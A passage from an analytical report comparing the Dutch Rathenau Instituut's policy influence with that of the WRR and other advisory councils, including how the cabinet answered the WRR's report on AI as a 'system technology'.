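In 2023 the Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut, chaired by Buitendijk, found that the institute seemed somewhat removed from the European policy agenda, even though the EU makes many of the relevant rules on digital technology. It suggested that more effort on that agenda could be worthwhile, and that the institute could make its political impact in Europe more visible. The committee was more positive about research policy, where it saw the institute increasingly analysing European plans.

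The deepfakes study fits this verdict, because the Commission had written its rule before the study came out. More recent work has tended to reach the EU institutions through the Dutch government, if at all. For example, Van Marum responded to the report on online tracking by promising to press for simpler cookie rules.

The work for PACE fits the verdict less well. The institute was involved while the politician was still drafting, and members voted for versions of both rights it had proposed. The Council of Europe is not the EU, and the governments did not take up the rights, but a distant observer could not have achieved this much. The committee had to judge the institute's contribution to the European Parliament as well as to the Dutch parliament, yet it mentions neither the PACE recommendation nor the deepfakes study in its section on political impact. None of the five outsiders it interviewed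 came from a European institution.

The Rathenau Instituut's self-evaluation made the committee's work harder. Its summary of the impact of *Human rights in the robot age* described the Dutch government's response but left out the recommendation that PACE had adopted.

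## How its influence compares with the WRR and other advisory councils

Dutch ministers have no legal duty to respond to the Rathenau Instituut's reports. The decree that sets out the institute's tasks, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009), requires the education minister to give parliament a position only on the institute's work programme and its five-yearly evaluation. The explanatory note places the institute outside the official advisory councils. Ronald Plasterk, who signed the decree as education minister, received *Opwaarderen* eight years later as interior minister and left the response to his successor.

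### Who has to answer whom

Parliament gave the advisory councils a stronger position in the framework act that governs them, the *Kaderwet adviescolleges* (Staatsblad, 1996). A minister who has asked a council for policy advice must give both chambers his or her view of it within three months. The same deadline applies when a council advises on the main lines of policy on its own initiative. A minister who needs longer must explain why. The act as passed sets no penalty for lateness and no deadline for responding to advice that one of the chambers requested.

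The government later tried to abolish this duty. Opponents in the House argued that councils would lose their function in political debate if ministers could ignore them, and cited the Council of State, which saw the advice as part of democratic checks and balances. The opponents seem to have won, because the title of the bill that the House passed in March 2015, the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Kaderwet adviescolleges houdende vermindering van het maximum aantal leden* (2015), mentions only reducing the maximum number of council members.

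The WRR has a weaker right to an answer than an ordinary council. Under its founding act, the Staatsblad's *Instellingswet W.R.R* (1976), it sends its reports to the government through the prime minister, who then informs it of the cabinet's findings. The act sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to tell parliament. When the framework act came into force, Christian Democrats in the House doubted that the WRR's task was different from that of other councils. Parliament still exempted it from the framework act, in the Staatsblad's *Wet van 11 december 1997 tot wijziging van de Instellingswet W.R.R* (1998). The WRR does have two rights that the institute lacks: government bodies must give it the information it needs, and the cabinet must hear the WRR about the findings if the WRR asks.

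The institute therefore depends on a chamber or a minister wanting a response. The House asked for one to *Opwaarderen*, to the human rights report and to the study of online tracking. For the tracking study, state secretary Eddie van Marum also promised during a debate on 2 October 2025 to reply before the Christmas recess, and the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties sent his letter on 19 December. Such a promise works much like a legal deadline, but a member has to obtain it.

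Making the institute an advisory council would have made little difference in these two cases. The three-month rule would have covered *Opwaarderen*, since the interior minister had formally requested it. But Plasterk could have met the rule by telling the chambers that the next cabinet would respond, which is more or less what he did. The rule would not have covered the tracking study, because a House committee had requested it.

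### The WRR's report on AI

In March 2018 Ollongren, then interior minister, announced in her response to the institute's two reports that the cabinet would ask the WRR for advice on the impact of AI on public values. She introduced the request by agreeing with the institute that the effects of technology needed more research. The request used the institute's own term, and she promised to include its idea that robots should improve human relationships, not replace them. This is good evidence that the institute helped to put the question before the WRR. But the WRR had already written about big data and about robots at work, and quite possibly would have taken up AI anyway.

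The WRR published *Opgave AI* in November 2021, more than three and a half years after the announcement. The English edition is *Mission AI*, by Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers. They interviewed over 170 experts, including Rinie van Est and Linda Kool of the Rathenau Instituut. The institute therefore had some access to the study, but so did Microsoft, the tax authority and the police.

The report's central idea is that AI is a "system technology", comparable to the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. The WRR's visual summary, *Opgave ai. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie in beeld*, lists three characteristics of such a technology: it turns up everywhere, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. Nobody can predict all its effects, so the WRR looked at how societies had absorbed earlier system technologies and derived five lasting tasks for government,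 with two recommendations for each.

The cabinet (2022) responded on 7 October 2022 in a letter signed by six ministers and state secretaries, and went through the recommendations one by one in an annex.

| Task | What the WRR recommended | What the cabinet answered |
|---|---|---|
| Demystification: understanding what AI is | Make learning about AI an explicit aim of government; help the public understand it, starting with algorithm registers | Agreed to both and promised a register, eventually a compulsory one |
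| Contextualisation: making AI work in practice | Choose the fields in which the Netherlands wants to develop and use AI; train and certify people who work with it | Declined to choose fields; agreed that the interaction between people and AI needs attention, but promised no system of certificates |
| Engagement: involving society | Help civil society organisations deal with AI; improve feedback between developers, users and the people affected | Listed existing programmes for the first and endorsed the second |
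| Regulation: setting rules | Draw up a broad legislative agenda; use the law to steer surveillance, data collection and concentration of power | Pointed mainly to EU legislation |
| Positioning: the country's place in the world | Practise "AI diplomacy"; defend the country against information warfare and the export of digital dictatorship | Pointed to work with EU partners and like-minded countries |

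The cabinet praised the WRR's report but had already planned much of what it offered in reply. It cited an information strategy from September 2021, two months before the report came out. The two million euros a year for digital skills came from the coalition agreement. A footnote to the cabinet's promise of a register refers to two earlier House papers, apparently the Klaver and Dassen motions, so the WRR can claim only part of the credit for it.

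The cabinet said it did not choose fields because AI has such broad effects that it preferred to support knowledge useful to many sectors. This is a reasonable reply, in which the cabinet used the WRR's own description of AI to argue against one of the WRR's recommendations.

The WRR's closing recommendation, which would have changed the government's own organisation the most, was to create a coordination centre for AI, backed by a new ministerial subcommittee that would discuss AI regularly. In a presentation of *Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie*, the WRR said the centre would bring government bodies together, collect expertise, support policymakers, alert politicians to new developments and act as the official contact point under the EU's AI Act.

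The cabinet set up neither. Civil servants explained why in *MR* (2022), a note from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat for the Council of Ministers. The cabinet had decided against a new subcommittee when it took office. Officials had discussed a smaller "AI unit", but the ministries could not agree on its design or staffing. Ministries would instead coordinate through existing meetings and a new digitalisation committee of senior civil servants, which would keep discussing how to improve coordination.

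The House's Digital Affairs committee debated the response on 25 January 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). Two months later, Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga brought up the coordination centre again in a motion, reminding the House that the WRR considered existing AI policy inadequate (*Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga*, 2023).

By then the government had kept some of its more practical promises. It had opened the register, though the legal duty never followed. The new algorithm supervisor, which the WRR had not recommended, had also started work.

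The WRR's vocabulary has lasted better than its plan for a coordination centre. In a 2025 letter about a national AI facility, the cabinet still introduced AI as a "system technology", the WRR's term. The Rathenau Instituut believes its own reports similarly helped make the term "public values" more central to the debate on digitalisation.

The institute's proposal on human contact was less successful. None of the WRR's recommendations includes it, and the cabinet did not mention it in its letter. Ollongren had promised to pass the subject on, but it seems to have been overlooked.

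### Did a statutory position bring a better answer?

| | *Opwaarderen* | *Opgave AI* | *De prijs van gratis internet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by | Rathenau Instituut | WRR | Rathenau Instituut |
| Who asked for it | Interior minister, after a motion in the Senate | Cabinet | House committee on Digital Affairs |
| Publication | 9 February 2017 | November 2021 | June 2025 |
| Response | 9 March 2018 | 7 October 2022 | 19 December 2025 |
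| Months between | 13 | About 11 | 6 |
| Accepted | Three of five recommendations, at least in part | Most of the general aims, but not the choice of fields or the coordination centre | Better protection within the present system; the two alternatives deferred |
| Result | Public values included in the cabinet's approach to digitalisation | A register without a legal duty; no coordination centre | Promises to raise awareness and press for simpler cookie rules |

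The government answered the WRR two months sooner than it answered the institute on *Opwaarderen*, but elections distort the comparison because both reports came out before a new cabinet had been formed. Counted from when the new cabinet took office, the institute waited about half as long as the WRR. Ollongren's cabinet took office in October 2017 and answered the institute in a little over four months, while the next cabinet took office in January 2022 and needed almost nine months to answer the WRR.

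*Opgave AI* was also harder to answer. It ran to 512 pages, according to the trade magazine Computable, and affected almost every ministry. Officials at the education, social affairs and defence ministries all asked for changes to the draft response. The House had planned to debate the response on 6 October 2022 but moved the debate to January, and the letter arrived on 7 October. The timing of the response seems to have depended more on the parliamentary calendar than on any statute.

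With a House debate approaching, ministers answered the Rathenau Instituut's 2026 study of social media and elections in less than three months. They met the deadline that applies to the advisory councils, although no law required them to.

The WRR did not get a much firmer answer either. The cabinet responded to every recommendation, including the ones it rejected, whereas Ollongren had not addressed two of the five in *Opwaarderen*. Ministers may treat a statutory adviser more carefully, but on the day the cabinet answered the WRR, Van Huffelen also accepted everything the institute had recommended in *Algoritmes afwegen*, which was mostly about applying existing rules better. Ministers probably find such advice easier to accept than a proposal to reorganise their ministries or the advertising market, whoever gives it.

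Three reports are too few to support a stronger conclusion. They are also unrepresentative, since all three got a response. The Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut counted more than a hundred reports by the institute from 2017 to 2022, but did not record how many ministers answered. If most got no response, the lack of a legal duty to respond matters more than this comparison suggests.

### Other councils

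The institute and the WRR share the subject with several other bodies, each of which has its own way into the policy process.

The Council of State has the most direct route to influence, because the government must consult it on every bill. In a 2021 publication on digitalisation, it recommended that public bodies be as transparent, consistent and verifiable as possible when they carry out laws automatically. Van Huffelen endorsed this recommendation in her letter to the Senate, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Reflectie op Notities van de Eerste Kamer over artificiële intelligentie* (2023), and gave it as the reason for several actions in her work programme. In the same passage, she responded to the institute's option of legal requirements for explaining algorithmic decisions mostly by pointing to existing law. But the Council of State had asked for less, since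 a minister can endorse as much transparency as possible without changing any law.

The Council for Public Administration (ROB) advises on how government and democracy work. Ollongren mentioned in 2018 that the cabinet had asked the ROB to study the opportunities and threats of digitalisation for democracy. This was one of two questions close to the institute's own work that went to bodies whose main task is to advise the government.

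The Social and Economic Council (SER) brings together employers' organisations and unions. Unlike the institute, it has members who can act on their own conclusions in companies and in wage negotiations. Its working group on the digital transition follows the effects of digitalisation and encourages debate. The cabinet cited this group in 2022 when it had to show, as part of its response to the WRR, that civil society was getting help with AI.

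The council for science, technology and innovation (AWTI) is closest to the institute in subject. The *Wet Adviesraad voor wetenschap, technologie en innovatie* (Staatsblad, 2014) made it a permanent advisory council. Its field overlaps mainly with the institute's second task, explaining how the science system works, and less with the institute's work on algorithms and rights. The evaluators name both the AWTI and the WRR among the audiences the institute wants to reach, so some of the institute's influence may pass through their advice. The SER, for example, used the institute's report on robots and jobs in its own advice. Counts of mentions in parliament would miss most of this indirect influence.

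In the most recent case, which involves foreign policy, the cabinet (2025) responded on 12 December 2025 to advice from the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) on AI, power and democratic values. In a joint letter, the ministers of foreign affairs and economic affairs and the state secretary for digitalisation wrote that the Netherlands and the EU had to strengthen their position in AI. A week later the cabinet responded to the Rathenau Instituut on online tracking and postponed the main choice.

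### Working without a mandate

The institute's supporters see its lack of formal power as an advantage. The Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut called its position unique in the Netherlands, because it works for the public debate, parliament, policymakers and science at once and connects them. Neither the newsletter readers nor the closer contacts in Berenschot's 2022 study questioned its independence.

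Under the framework act, ministers must respond to advisory councils, but they set each council's yearly work programme and can change it. The Rathenau Instituut's board adopts its own programme after consulting the minister, who can only comment. The WRR also sets its own programme, but may publish a report only after the cabinet has taken note of it. The institute can send members of parliament a briefing in the week of a debate without going through a minister first. On a fast-moving subject like AI, this may well be more useful than a minister's written response three months later.

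On the other view, politicians can simply ignore such a body, and its style of advice makes this easier. The evaluators reported that politicians sometimes find its recommendations too indefinite to turn into policy. They attributed this to the institute covering too many sectors to go deeply into each. Some scientists also complain that its work isn't scientific enough. The evaluators saw growing competition from other groups that study the effects of technology. They advised the institute to do less original research and spend more time combining other people's findings and turning them into recommendations.

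This criticism has some merit, but the WRR's experience suggests that a precise proposal is not enough to secure adoption either. The WRR proposed a coordination centre with a list of functions and a ministerial subcommittee above it, one of the most definite recommendations in this field, and the cabinet rejected it. The institute's alternatives to online tracking were also clear enough for Van Marum to explain what they would mean for advertisers and websites. In his letter he deferred them because he wanted those consequences studied further and thought the Netherlands could not make such a change alone.

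A definite recommendation lets members of parliament check the government's response. Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga could raise the coordination centre again five months after the response because the WRR had specifically recommended it. Members would find it harder to follow up on the accord on public values that the Rathenau Instituut proposed in *Opwaarderen*. Ollongren never responded to the proposal, which set no date, put no one in charge and named no first step.
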